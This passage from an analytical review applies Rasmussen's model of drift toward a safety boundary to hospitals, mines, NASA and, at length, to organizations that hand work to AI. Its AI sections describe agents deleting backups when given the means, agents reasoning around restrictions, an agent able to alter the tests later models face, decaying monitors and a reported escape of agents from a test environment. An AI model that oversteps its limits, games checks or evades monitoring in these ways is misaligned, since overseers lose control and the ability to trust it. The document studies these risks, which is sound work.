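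A disappointing accident record does not prove that drivers are taking more risks. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggested that many people could not get the full benefit from the brakes, even if they understood them, and that younger men might be better able to press the pedal hard enough. A company that saw the same result after installing new safety equipment might wrongly blame staff carelessness when the equipment was hard to use.

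A review by a Flemish road safety centre, Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), found that drivers' adaptation "sometimes" offsets the intended benefit of a safety measure. It distinguishes risk compensation, in which people respond to a change in risk and may lose only part of the benefit (a fifth, say), from risk homeostasis, in which they return to their original level of risk and lose all of it. The evidence that people compensate to some extent is much better than the evidence that they always compensate fully.

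Rasmussen accepted that people compensate, but he thought they respond to how the car behaves near the limit of control. He thought they might appear to keep risk constant only because researchers had concentrated on accidents and errors. He argued that his view matched the work of Taylor, who had observed that drivers try to keep their level of arousal constant and speed up when the road becomes too easy.

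The two explanations differ on airbags, which make a crash less dangerous but do not change how the car brakes or corners. Wilde's theory predicts that drivers who know they have an airbag will take more risks. Rasmussen's explanation gives much less reason to expect this, because the car feels the same and the driver still loses control at the same point. The Washington researchers' overall conclusion covers airbags and anti-lock brakes together, so it can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

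Rasmussen's explanation could also reconcile the Munich and NHTSA results. Anti-lock brakes do nothing until a wheel is about to lock, so a driver who never brakes that hard won't feel any difference. A taxi driver working long hours in a city probably will notice them working, and can learn to rely on them. Neither study was designed to test this explanation, but it suggests that people use up extra protection fastest when they can feel it working.

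Many industrial defences are like airbags in that operators don't notice them in normal work. On Rasmussen's reading, operators may not respond to the extra protection at all. Their managers might, if they know a plant has a new automatic shutdown system and decide it can run with fewer staff. Studies of individual drivers can't show how often this happens, because the driver who chooses the speed is also the person at risk.

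### The 2005 warning about hospital technology

Cook and Rasmussen were similarly concerned that marginal creep might offset the benefits of information technology in hospitals. For example, a nurse might use a bar-code system to scan a patient's wristband and a drug, and get a warning if they don't match. After a year without a serious mistake, managers might give each nurse more patients or drop a second check by a colleague.

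The saturated hospital suggests how this could happen. Cook and Rasmussen wrote that modern management and information systems had helped hospitals become more efficient, but that this efficiency also removed the spare capacity that used to absorb sudden rises in demand. When staff can see every empty bed, they can fill it sooner. The technology works as intended, but the hospital uses the gain to treat more patients, which leaves less capacity for a surge.

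The tighter coupling that technology brings can also restrict how staff respond to local conditions, as Cook and Rasmussen saw in some bar-code systems for medicines. For example, if the computer does not accept a drug until the pharmacy has entered the order, a nurse with an urgent case has to wait or work around the system. The workaround may be the safest choice at the time, but it can become routine.

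Cook and Rasmussen had no measurements of how much safety hospitals had gained or lost in this way. They presented the warning as a reason to assess new systems as carefully as commercial aviation does. A hospital could test the warning by recording medication errors, staffing and second checks for several years before and after it introduced the scanners. Counting only the mismatches that the scanners caught could lead it to report a success while the rest of its safety margin was shrinking. The same before-and-after comparison would also suit AI review tools.

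## What simulations of the migration show

Researchers can run a computer model of a hospital or shipping company a hundred times to see how often its practice reaches the safety boundary, which nobody can do with a real organization. In the model, they also know how strong each pressure is and where the boundary lies, but only because they chose these values themselves.

### A model with two pressures and chance

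In a very simple model, a company starts 10 units from the safety boundary. Each week the gradient moves practice 0.3 units toward the boundary, and a safety campaign, the counter-gradient, moves it back 0.1. Practice also varies at random from week to week. The net movement is 0.2 units a week, so practice reaches the boundary after 50 weeks on average (10 ÷ 0.2).

Individual companies vary widely around that average. If the weekly variation has a standard deviation of 1 unit, more than one in ten such companies will reach the boundary within 20 weeks, and about one in twelve will still not have reached it after two years. All of them are under the same pressure, so two years without reaching the boundary is only weak evidence about whether a company is migrating.

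Now suppose the company strengthens its campaign until the two pressures are equal, and only random variation moves practice. Very cautious work costs too much, so there is also an economic limit, 20 units from the safety boundary, that turns practice back. The average time to reach the safety boundary is then

*T* = (2*Lx* − *x*²) / *σ*²

Here *x* is the starting distance from the safety boundary, *L* is the distance from that boundary to the economic limit, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the weekly variation. With *x* = 10, *L* = 20 and *σ* = 1, the average time to cross the boundary is 300 weeks, or nearly six years. Doubling *σ* to 2 cuts the average to 75 weeks. Cancelling the pressure therefore delays the crossing but does not prevent it.

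If the counter-gradient exceeds the gradient by *m* units a week, the formula becomes

*T* = (*σ*²/2*m*²) · e^(2*mL*/*σ*²) · (1 − e^(−2*mx*/*σ*²)) − *x*/*m*

A negative *m* represents a net pressure toward the boundary.

| Net weekly pressure | Average time, variation of 1 unit | Average time, variation of 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 toward the boundary | 50 weeks | 38 weeks |
| None | 300 weeks | 75 weeks |
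| 0.1 away from the boundary | About 2,260 weeks | About 114 weeks |

The formulas treat movement as continuous. Simulating it in weekly steps gives times up to about a third longer, but the same pattern.

In the bottom row, a counter-gradient slightly stronger than the gradient gives the company about 43 years on average if its practice is steady, but only about two years if its swings are twice as large. Large swings can therefore matter as much as pressure. This supports Cook and Rasmussen's concern about organizations that have "gone solid", because losing slack makes the swings larger.

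The middle row shows how accident reconstructions can mislead. Every path that ends in a crossing has moved from 10 units to zero, so an investigator working back from the accident would find that practice had got worse. The investigator might blame cost pressure, although the pressures had cancelled out. The timing of accidents doesn't reveal the difference either, because a company that starts 60 units from the boundary and moves toward it at 0.2 units a week also takes 300 weeks on average. To tell the two companies apart, somebody has to measure practice along the way.

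### Rasmussen's diagram as feedback loops

The pressures in this example are constant. In a real company they may depend on how close practice has come to the boundary, and modellers often represent this with system dynamics. They describe an organization as stocks, which build up or drain away like water in a bath, and the flows that change them. Stocks and flows form feedback loops, which either counteract a change (balancing loops) or amplify it (reinforcing loops).

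In 2021 J. B. Morrison and R. L. Wears published a system-dynamics model of Rasmussen's diagram. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) describe its structure and extend it to shipping companies in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*. Morrison and Wears reduced the diagram to one vertical scale, with the safety boundary at the bottom and a single boundary for both workload and efficiency at the top. Safety pressure pushes the operating point up and efficiency pressure pushes it down, so it can settle between the boundaries.

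Two reinforcing loops can upset this balance. One is marginal creep. When practice crosses the marginal boundary without an accident, safety pressure rises briefly. But once the company has moved the boundary down, practice is further from it and safety pressure is weaker than before.

The other loop concerns efficiency. When practice moves down without an accident, the company comes to expect the lower cost, so the efficiency boundary moves down too. This increases the pressure for efficiency and pushes practice down again. Rasmussen's gradients can therefore grow stronger as practice migrates, while the resistance to them weakens. A company that stopped setting tougher targets after each safe year would interrupt this loop without spending more on safety.

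Nizar and colleagues thought that workload and efficiency should not share a single boundary in a model of ships, where managers work ashore and the crew is at sea. To save money, for example, a company may sail a ship without a third mate. The remaining officers work longer hours and find shortcuts, often without telling the managers. The extended model therefore treats workload separately. Greater efficiency pressure increases workload, which leads to larger "excursions", or movements of practice toward the safety boundary.

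Nizar and colleagues compared two versions of the company. Managers knew about only some of the excursions on board in one version and all of them in the other when they decided how hard to push for safety or efficiency. The researchers ran each version 100 times for each of four periods.

| Simulated period | Average accidents, partial knowledge | Average accidents, full knowledge | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
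| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

With partial knowledge, the company's accident rate rose from 0.4 in the first year to about 0.9 a year and then stayed near that level, judging by the differences between the periods. Each run began in equilibrium, so practice seems to have deteriorated early and then settled at a more dangerous level. This is closer to the balance that Amalberti and his colleagues described in factories than to endless migration.

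The benefit of full knowledge is not very surprising, because managers in the model can respond only to what they know. Its size depends on numbers that Nizar and colleagues assumed. Their scale has no physical units, and they set out to reproduce patterns of behaviour rather than predict particular values. The table supports Rasmussen's argument that a controller needs a good measuring channel, but it doesn't show that better reporting would prevent 41% of a shipping company's accidents.

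### When losses increase the pressure

*A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2001) models a coal mine in Nova Scotia where methane and coal dust exploded on 9 May 1992, killing 26 miners. The mine had opened about a year before the explosion, in an area with few jobs. A local power company had agreed to pay for 275,000 tonnes of coal a year even if it didn't need them, but it didn't have to pay if the mine couldn't deliver. Workers complained about the mine's safety, but according to one account Cooke cites, neither managers nor the government listened.

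Cooke divided the mine into production, physical capacity, the workforce and safety, and connected these four parts in a vicious circle. Incidents such as roof falls reduce the mine's capacity, so orders go unfilled. Managers push harder for production and become relatively less committed to safety. Conditions get worse, miners take more risks, and there are more incidents.

Changes in the workforce can make the circle worse. Experienced miners leave when incidents increase, and managers who care less about safety provide less training. The replacements then have less experience, which in the model also makes them less committed to safety. Other loops counteract this, because incidents can also alarm managers and miners into taking more care. Whether the mine recovers depends on which loops are stronger and how quickly they act.

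This differs from Rasmussen's diagram, in which practice migrates because less safe ways of working save money or effort. At Westray, unsafe conditions were expensive. In March 1992, unsafe ground forced miners to leave a whole section, which was eventually abandoned. If Cooke is right, managers can respond to such losses by trying to make up the lost production, so showing them that accidents cost money may not be enough to improve safety.

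Cooke's link between the incidents and the explosion is weaker. He expected an explosion to become inevitable once incidents reached a "critical mass", reasoning that a major accident is the tip of an iceberg of smaller ones. But as Lee and Vicente pointed out, minor incidents and catastrophes can have different causes. At Westray, the same neglect could have led to both roof falls and methane build-up, but a mine could have many roof falls and still have good ventilation.

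Cooke argued that poor safety performance can continue long after managers commit to improving it, because training and experience take time to build. A company that drops a safety programme after six months because injuries haven't fallen may be stopping too soon. Researchers testing whether practice moves back under counter-pressure must allow for the same delay.

### When success makes people less careful

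*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) starts with a small model of how NASA's safety eroded before the loss of *Columbia*. In the model, when NASA meets its launch schedule, expectations and the pressure to launch more often both rise. This pressure and budget cuts reduce safety work. Fixing problems also makes people complacent, because the programme seems safe. Since years can pass without an accident, the cuts appear to do no harm, which encourages more of them.

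In the simulation, risk repeatedly rose unnoticed while safety work shrank, then fell again. Dulac and colleagues concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the programme looks most successful.

They then built a larger model with nine parts, including the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles and the skills of the safety staff. One simulation increased the share of work that NASA gave to contractors. Risk hardly changed until NASA could no longer integrate the contractors' work and oversee its safety, after which risk rose steeply. NASA could have handed over more work for years, found that each increase did no harm, and treated this as proof that the next one was safe.

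In another simulation, Dulac and colleagues gave more independence to the people who made safety decisions, as NASA was doing with a new Independent Technical Authority. This greatly increased NASA's potential to reduce risk. But they had represented the authority by putting better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff into the model, so the result only shows what the authority could achieve if it succeeded. They also listed about 250 ways it could fail, such as approving unsafe decisions or taking so long that it lost support, and used the model to choose which of these risks NASA should measure for early warning.

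The paper *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* extends the idea to industries that depend on complex equipment, such as aircraft or chemical plants. In its model, documented in *Supplement S1*, new equipment fails often, engineers learn from the failures, and failures become rarer. But people also forget and leave. Since people in the model learn only from failures, having fewer failures slows the learning that would replace the lost knowledge.

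The safe record also leads the regulator to see less risk, trust the company more and become willing to relax precautions that would limit a disaster, such as preventive maintenance. Meanwhile the industry revises its safety standards less often, even though new materials and new uses of the equipment gradually make those standards less relevant. The company also gives up some safety for productivity.

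A disaster happens in the model when the likelihood of a serious failure exceeds the capacity to prevent one. This likelihood follows, after a delay, the gap between ideal and actual safety:

*gap* = *S* − *O* × (*I* / *S*)

*S* is the ideal level of safety, *O* the safety of the company's operations and *I* the safety of the industry's standards. Suppose *S* is 1. If *O* and *I* are both 0.9, the gap is 0.19. If both fall to 0.8, the gap grows to 0.36. A preventive capacity of 0.4 would be enough for either gap, but if that capacity has fallen to 0.3 because of trust in the company, the gap of 0.36 eventually leads to disaster.

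The equation for the company's drift partly counteracts the trap. The company drifts faster the further its productivity falls short of its target, and fewer breakdowns raise productivity. A reliable plant therefore drifts more slowly in this part of the model, even as its record makes the regulator less careful. Whether a safe record is dangerous on balance depends on how strong and how fast these effects are. Caution can return after a disaster, or after a whistleblower causes a public outcry before anyone is hurt.

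In Cooke's model, safety can deteriorate because losses make managers push harder, whereas in the other two it deteriorates because success makes people less careful. Together, the models could explain a decline after either a bad year or a good one, so a decline alone doesn't confirm any of them. To test the models, researchers would have to record what companies did with their safety budgets and production targets after incidents and after long periods without any.

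### How closely the models match real organizations

A simulation can show that an explanation is coherent and sufficient. The modeller has to specify what affects what, how strongly and how soon, which exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a diagram. If the simulated organization becomes dangerous without a reckless manager or a sudden shock, then ordinary pressures and delays are enough to produce that result. A simulation can't show that a real organization works this way, or that its pressures have the strengths the modeller chose.

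Cooke's model of the Westray mine includes the most detail about a particular workplace. He set the contract at 5,500 tonnes a week and the mine's maximum capacity at 7,000. He assumed that it would take about three years to build 95% of the desired capacity, because Westray had taken three years to open. But he used "typical industry values" in the rules for managing coal stocks. He also planned to simulate 100 to 500 weeks, while the real mine lasted about a year, so there is no record to compare with most of the simulated period.

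Dulac and colleagues built their model from interviews with current and former NASA employees, accident reports, books and Leveson's long experience with the agency. They also tested each part separately, checking, for example, that resources for safety stayed constant without schedule or budget pressure. These tests can find mistakes in the equations, but they can't show how strongly schedule pressure affected the real NASA. Because the sources included reports on the accidents, the model's ability to explain those accidents is not independent evidence for the model.

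The confidence-trap model has 43 parameters. The supplement describes what happens with one set of values, and then what happens when the values are varied to look for flaws and for policies that might prevent disasters. Varying the values shows which assumptions matter most. But with so many parameters, several quite different explanations may fit the same short history of accidents.

Other safety models use data in different ways. Moizer (1999), in *System Dynamics Modelling of Occupational Safety*, tested a model inside a firm. *Investigation of Unsafe Acts Influence Law Based on System Dynamics Simulation* used the causes of 84 mine accidents in which coal and gas burst out. This bases the model on real events but leaves out cases that ended safely, a common problem. In *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD*, 15 professionals rated the initial safety of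 a laboratory's staff, equipment, environment and management at 70 or 75 out of 100. The researchers then set the decay rate of safety at 0.001. This rate matters more than the initial scores in a study of migration.

Repeated measurements could supply such a rate, but they can also mislead. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) examines this problem in software, where useful measurements are often shares of a whole. If a team spends 20 of its 100 weekly hours on testing and then hires people for a new project, the share may fall to 10% even though the team still tests for 20 hours. Krasnovsky warns that common anomaly-detection methods can flag a safe trade-off as growing risk. Engineers also keep replacing parts of the software, so a model that fitted last year's system may be out of date before a rare accident can test it.

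## How the account applies when an organization hands functions to AI

Rasmussen wrote about organizations in which people did the work and other people checked it. A company can now hand either job to AI, usually one task at a time. Researchers have used reasoning, imagined systems and comparisons with past accidents to argue that his account, or ideas close to it, also covers such delegation. They have not measured whether companies that delegate work to AI migrate toward a safety boundary, so their conclusions are hypotheses.

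### Where AI fits in the hierarchy of control

An AI system can do the work, check others' work, pass information to the levels above, or be the hazard that everyone else has to control. AI could fill all four roles at an insurance company.

| Role | Example at an insurer | What managers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The AI decides whether to pay a claim | How often it is wrong, and on which kinds of claim |
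| Controller | The AI checks decisions made by staff or other software | Which errors it misses, and who acts when it finds one |
| Reporting channel | The AI summarizes errors and complaints for the directors | What the summaries leave out |
| Hazardous process | The AI sends payments itself, faster than staff can follow | Which limits it must stay within, and whether anyone can stop it in time |

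One system can have several of these roles at once. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. The agent writes software inside the company that develops the agent. It explains its changes to the person who reviews them, so it is part of the channel that reports on its own work. It is also a hazard, because it can alter the company's infrastructure and perhaps the tests that later models have to pass.

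Rasmussen's questions about controllers apply to each role, starting with what the controller is trying to achieve. When AI fills the role, somebody has to turn that aim into data or instructions, which may not match it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used healthcare costs to measure how ill each patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

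Controllers also need to know the state of what they control. An experienced claims assessor may hear from a colleague that a garage has started inflating its repair bills, but an AI system won't have this information unless somebody adds it to the data. The problem is greater when AI is the reporting channel. If the AI summarizes forty complaints about one faulty rule as "general dissatisfaction", the directors have no reason to correct the rule. Carlucci and colleagues point to a similar weakness in code review. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with the code tends to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently, even when there is plenty of time.

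An AI's competence can change overnight when a company installs a new version, while the staff who monitor it are still looking for the old version's mistakes. Kroll and colleagues argue that people also make poor backups for automation, because they lose track of the situation when they are not actively in control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Video from inside the car had shown gaps in the driver's ability to take over, and Uber's reliance on a human backup did nothing to close them.

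Commitment is the hardest question to apply to an AI system. The forum post *Controlling AGI Risk* argues that society controls risk largely through laws, penalties, financial incentives and social approval, all of which target human attributes. Prison and fines are unlikely to deter an AI system. The post proposes a new layer of controls throughout society, but one reader objected that the proposal amounts to "Someone will have to do something." Existing controls still have some force as long as it is clear who is responsible for an AI system, because its owners and managers can go to prison or pay fines.

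The Australian human factors researcher Paul Salmon and his colleagues have begun to work out such controls for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence* describes a three-year project to design and test them. Some controls would be part of the AI and others part of the system around it, such as regulation, operating procedures and monitoring. Salmon wrote in *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (2025) that researchers had done little work on the interactions in that wider system.

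The team imagines a future system and looks for ways it could go wrong. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023) does this for an AI that manages road transport and concludes that a diverse set of controls is necessary. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues examine an uncrewed combat aircraft and find five kinds of risk, including poor performance, badly aligned goals and "enfeeblement". They acknowledge that risks are difficult to identify in advance because AGI doesn't exist yet. There is also no record of practice in such a system, so the method can suggest what to monitor but can't test whether practice migrates.

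Kroll and colleagues think this focus on future AI is a mistake because speculation about AGI distracts from how harm arises in systems already in use, where software, staff, incentives and management interact. Both groups agree, however, that a safe AI component doesn't guarantee a safe system, which is the point closest to Rasmussen's.

### Ten reviewers and 2,000 claims

Delegation could reduce safety without any component getting worse. Suppose staff at an insurer decide 400 claims a day, and ten reviewers check all of them, 40 each. If 1% of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of errors, they catch 3.2 of the 4 errors each day and miss 0.8.

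The insurer then hands the decisions to an AI system that is as accurate as its staff but handles 2,000 claims a day. The ten reviewers still check 400, which is now 20% of the total. The system makes 20 errors a day. About 4 are in the claims the reviewers check, and they catch 3.2 of these, as before, so 16.8 errors go undetected. Claims have risen fivefold and undetected errors 21-fold, though nobody has broken a rule or become less careful.

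A manager could easily miss this, because the reviewers report 3.2 errors a day both before and after the change. They used to find 80% of all errors and now find 16%. To see the difference, the manager has to apply the error rate in the sample to the claims that nobody checked.

After several quiet months, the manager halves the sample to 200 claims and gives half the reviewers other work. The remaining reviewers find only 1.6 errors a day, which can make it look as if the AI has improved, but undetected errors rise to 18.4 a day. This resembles marginal creep, since the earlier practice of checking one claim in five was already a departure from checking them all.

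Next, the insurer buys a second AI system to check all 2,000 decisions. In a trial on errors that staff had made in earlier years, it caught 80%. But both systems use the same model, and half of the first system's 20 errors come from misreading the policy wording in a way that the second system does too. The second system catches none of those 10 errors and 8 of the other 10, so 12 get through. The human reviewers find about one of the 12 in their sample, leaving 11. That is fewer than the earlier 18.4, but three times as many as the manager would have expected from the trial.

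Finally, the experienced reviewers leave, and their replacements, who have never decided a claim themselves, catch only half of the errors they see. Undetected errors barely rise, because people were already catching so few. The greater loss is that the number of errors reviewers find becomes a weaker signal of how many occur. Suppose an update then doubles the errors from the shared misreading, from 10 a day to 20. The experienced reviewers would have found about 1.8 a day, up from about 1. The new reviewers find 1.1, close to what their predecessors found before the update, so the manager may see nothing unusual.

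| Stage | Errors a day | AI checker catches | People catch | Nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide 400 claims, reviewers check all | 4 | – | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| AI decides 2,000, reviewers check 400 | 20 | – | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Reviewers check 200 | 20 | – | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| Second AI checks all, reviewers check 200 | 20 | 8 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| New reviewers replace experienced ones | 20 | 8 | 0.6 | 11.4 |
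| Update doubles the shared misreading | 30 | 8 | 1.1 | 20.9 |

These results follow from invented figures, and a real insurer could do better. If its reviewers chose the 400 riskiest claims instead of a random sample, and those claims contained half of the errors, they would catch 8 errors a day instead of 3.2. Customers would also report some errors, although they are more likely to complain about a refused claim than an overpayment. The example assumes that reviewers stay equally alert when they check the AI's work, which only measurement can establish.

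### What carries over from Rasmussen's account

The cost gradient applies with little change. At the insurer, each step saved money or let the same staff process more claims. The effort gradient still acts on the people who supervise the AI, since reading dozens of correct decisions to find one error is tedious and rarely seems worthwhile.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes similar steps at a software developer. Teams start with low-risk uses of AI, such as testing small pieces of code or writing documentation. Eventually AI writes most of the new software, and staff understand less and less of what it does. The paper argues that they then lose practical control even if the AI remains aligned, meaning it still does what its developers intend. It calls this a predictable tendency that companies must actively resist. It bases this claim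 on experience in other industries, where most of the evidence comes from organizations that had accidents.

Defences can also decay unnoticed, and Carlucci and colleagues describe how several could decay together. In their model company, one set of policies governs how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how staff review its code and when monitoring raises an alarm. Over several months, managers grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove alarms that have never caught a real problem. They also leave review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but managers make them all under the same pressures, and each one reduces the margin of control. Carlucci and colleagues call this "correlated control drift", and the barriers in an industrial plant can weaken together in the same way.

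Regulation is also likely to lag behind AI, as it has behind earlier technology. The post *Engineering a Safer World* points out a dilemma in Nancy Leveson's book of the same name. Leveson writes that government has to step in when companies can't or won't protect the public, but that standards can take years. She would prefer company managers to take responsibility for safety themselves.

Recent AI laws partly follow the general-duty approach that Rasmussen described. California requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union imposes similar obligations. But Carlucci and colleagues note that regulators don't generally require data on whether the safeguards still work months later. A regulator who reads only the published framework is exercising open-loop control, because they know only what the company planned to do.

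### Where AI may behave differently

An AI agent doesn't get tired or bored, so the effort gradient shouldn't affect it the way it does a worker washing the rolls of a printing press. If the insurer's software checks the policy number on the first claim, it will still check it on the ten-thousandth. Handing tedious precautions to AI could therefore prevent the kind of neglect Rasmussen saw among reactor operators.

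Agents can still take their own shortcuts. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports an experiment with five AI models in six kinds of work. The experimenters varied the pressure on the agent to reach its goal, how well it was informed of its limits, and whether it had the means to cross them. In one task, crossing the limit meant deleting a backup copy of a dataset. Over 1,200 runs, poor information about the limits did not cause a violation unless the agent also had the means to commit one. This supports Rasmussen's wish to make boundaries visible, but it also suggests that removing the means to cross them can protect an organization when the agent is poorly informed.

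*Agentic Pressure* (2026) makes a stronger claim, based on a mathematical model in which scarce resources and urgent requests push an agent past a safety threshold. In the model, more capable agents cross the threshold more easily because they are better at reasoning their way around restrictions. The model treats this movement as inevitable under its assumptions, which include that an agent gives up safety whenever doing so serves its goal better. Experiments are needed to test whether real agents behave this way.

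An AI agent that starts every task afresh might take a dangerous shortcut on its first day, but it can't gradually turn that shortcut into a habit as workers do. Its practice would migrate over months only if somebody loosened its instructions, gave it a memory of past tasks, or retrained it on results that reward the shortcut.

Copies of one AI model are also more alike than colleagues are. If two human reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4%, or 0.8 of the insurer's 20 errors a day. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions may miss nearly the same 20%, leaving about 4 errors a day. The second check then costs money and reassures the manager but catches almost nothing extra. Using a different model or giving the checker other information could help. Similarity also makes errors easier to correct, because a developer can fix every copy at once, whereas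 a manager has to retrain ten people one by one.

The checks on an AI's work can gradually come to share the work's flaws. Carlucci and colleagues describe an agent that reads a company's existing code before writing more. As staff approve its work, more of the code, documentation and tests reflect its judgement. If the agent tends to overlook a kind of security flaw, its tests will probably miss that flaw too. Reviewers who compare new code with old code may then see nothing unusual.

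AI could also make practice easier to observe than it was in most of the organizations Rasmussen studied. An insurer can store every decision with the data behind it, and can run the same 500 old claims through each new version of the AI to compare the results. Investigators had no such repeated measurements of the technician's wiring at Clapham Junction.

Logs, however, may record that a reviewer clicked "approve" after four seconds but not whether she read the claim. Kroll and colleagues note that software tools automatically record every change to the code, while the reasons for changing its requirements often exist only in informal notes. They also warn that records become "expensive but meaningless rituals" when companies produce them simply to satisfy a requirement. A company could have a complete record of what its AI did and still not know when its own staff stopped examining the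 results.

### When AI moves practice away from the boundary

An AI system may be safer than the people it replaces. The insurer's original process left an undetected error in 0.2% of claims. If reviewers check one claim in five, an AI system would match that rate if it made errors in about 0.24% of decisions (0.24% × 0.84 ≈ 0.2%). A system that made errors in 0.1% would do better than the old process, even though people checked far fewer claims.

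Even at that accuracy, about 1.7 undetected errors a day would reach customers instead of 0.8, because the insurer would be handling five times as many claims. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what would have happened to the extra 1,600 claims. If customers would otherwise have waited months for a decision, delegating the work to AI may have prevented more harm than it caused.

*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) examines a case in which AI adds protection. When a ship takes on liquid hydrogen as fuel, a leak can form a cloud that ignites. An automatic system shuts everything down if the hydrogen concentration reaches the flammable limit. The AI predicts whether this will happen in the next 200 seconds, which gives operators time to prevent the shutdown. The automatic shutdown stays in place, so operators gain a warning without losing an existing defence.

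They could still lose some of the benefit. Flehmig and colleagues point out that a very reliable AI, combined with untrained or inattentive operators, can produce a culture of complacency. To represent such effects, they multiply the usual estimate of risk by a factor for "socio-technical alignment":

*R* = *STA* × {⟨*s*, *f*, *c*⟩}

Here *s* is an accident scenario, *f* its likelihood and *c* its consequences. *STA* is 1 if the AI, the operators and the organization work together adequately, less than 1 if they work together well, and up to 2 if they work together badly. If the AI halved the likelihood of an accident but *STA* rose from 1 to 2, the two changes would cancel out.

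The equation is a useful reminder but not yet a way to measure risk. Flehmig and colleagues propose estimating *STA* from technical transparency, the operators' competence and the organization's safety culture, but they don't specify how to combine them. They compare two designs qualitatively and don't calculate the risk of either. An analyst could change the result considerably by choosing a different value for *STA*.

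The AI may work exactly as intended at both the insurer and the hydrogen operator. The insurer uses it to replace staff and lets checking fall behind, while the hydrogen operator uses it to add a warning and keeps its shutdown system. If the hydrogen operator later cut its control room staff because the AI was so reliable, its practice could also begin to migrate toward the safety boundary.

### AI developers under competitive pressure

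Companies that develop AI also delegate work to it, and they compete to release new systems quickly. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that these companies are predisposed to drift toward failure however capable their products become. The paper applies Vaughan's account of *Challenger* and compares the shuttle programme with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

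Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in this history. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution. Past success makes the next risk look acceptable. Divisions between departments keep information from those who could act on it. Outside regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee.

The Boeing case shows how these mechanisms can work through official procedures. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old airframe and added software to correct the aircraft's handling. The software was originally meant to act only in rare situations when the nose pitched steeply upward. Boeing then gave it more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In both crashes, faulty sensor data led the software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator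 was supposed to oversee.

Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether a product has passed. They also point to safety researchers who resigned in protest, and to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Boeing had decades of experience with the 737, they note, but AI developers have no mature standard, so common practice becomes the baseline. In Rasmussen's model, the marginal boundary may then move outwards without anybody noticing a departure from the norm.

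Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak, writing that "consistency is not proof". A developer that revises its safety policy may be giving in to competition, or it may have learned that the old policy was badly designed. Resignations don't show which explanation is right either. The paper adds that AI failures are harder to recognize than a worn O-ring, and that AI developers are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing was. Its three accidents were chosen because they were well documented, so they can show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms lead to disaster. The paper also cites Sedlar and colleagues' review as evidence that the mechanisms appear in every industry, although the review mainly included papers that already used the concept.

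One proposed way to separate learning from normalization is to collect every published version of the developers' safety policies, code each change as stricter or looser, and compare its timing with that of other events. Changes should follow new safety information if developers are learning, and policies should become looser after competitors' releases if they are normalizing risk. This would test Rasmussen's prediction about the direction of movement. But if competitors release products every few weeks, almost every change will closely follow a release, so researchers would also need evidence of what the company discussed when it made the change.

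Carlucci and colleagues studied the same kind of company by mapping its controls. They reconstructed a generic AI developer from public documents, then used three methods from safety engineering to look for gaps in a company's published plans, control actions that could come too late, and ordinary variations that could combine into a hazard.

The published plans describe safeguards such as access controls and code review in detail, but often name no person or team to keep the underlying policies up to date. They name no one with the authority to pause or restrict the AI, or to report incidents. One role has the power to expand the use of a new model before a full audit, but no corresponding role has the power to reduce it. In Rasmussen's terms, the plans describe many barriers but do not identify several of the controllers.

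Delay is another weakness, because a monitor and a shutdown command can both work perfectly and still act too late. Developers often monitor an agent's work after its session ends, so staff may approve the code before a warning arrives. If monitoring takes 30 minutes and an agent makes one change a minute, the agent can make 30 more changes before anybody sees a warning about the first.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that they have not confirmed any of these problems inside a real company. A developer may have assigned a responsibility without saying so publicly. One of their methods works best with direct observation of daily work, but they had only descriptions of how the work should proceed. The same method assumes that people and systems are trying to do their jobs, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls. They also used language models to suggest possible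 hazards, and although they reviewed the suggestions themselves, the models may have influenced which hazards they considered.

The paper discards some ideas, including a way for an agent to smuggle out data, which was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards. This makes the remaining scenarios more credible, but the next step is to measure them. The paper recommends that developers track the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, the quality of reviews, the delay between a warning and a response, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Companies could publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence. Repeated over several years, these measurements could show whether practice was migrating before an accident happened.

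### A budget for errors

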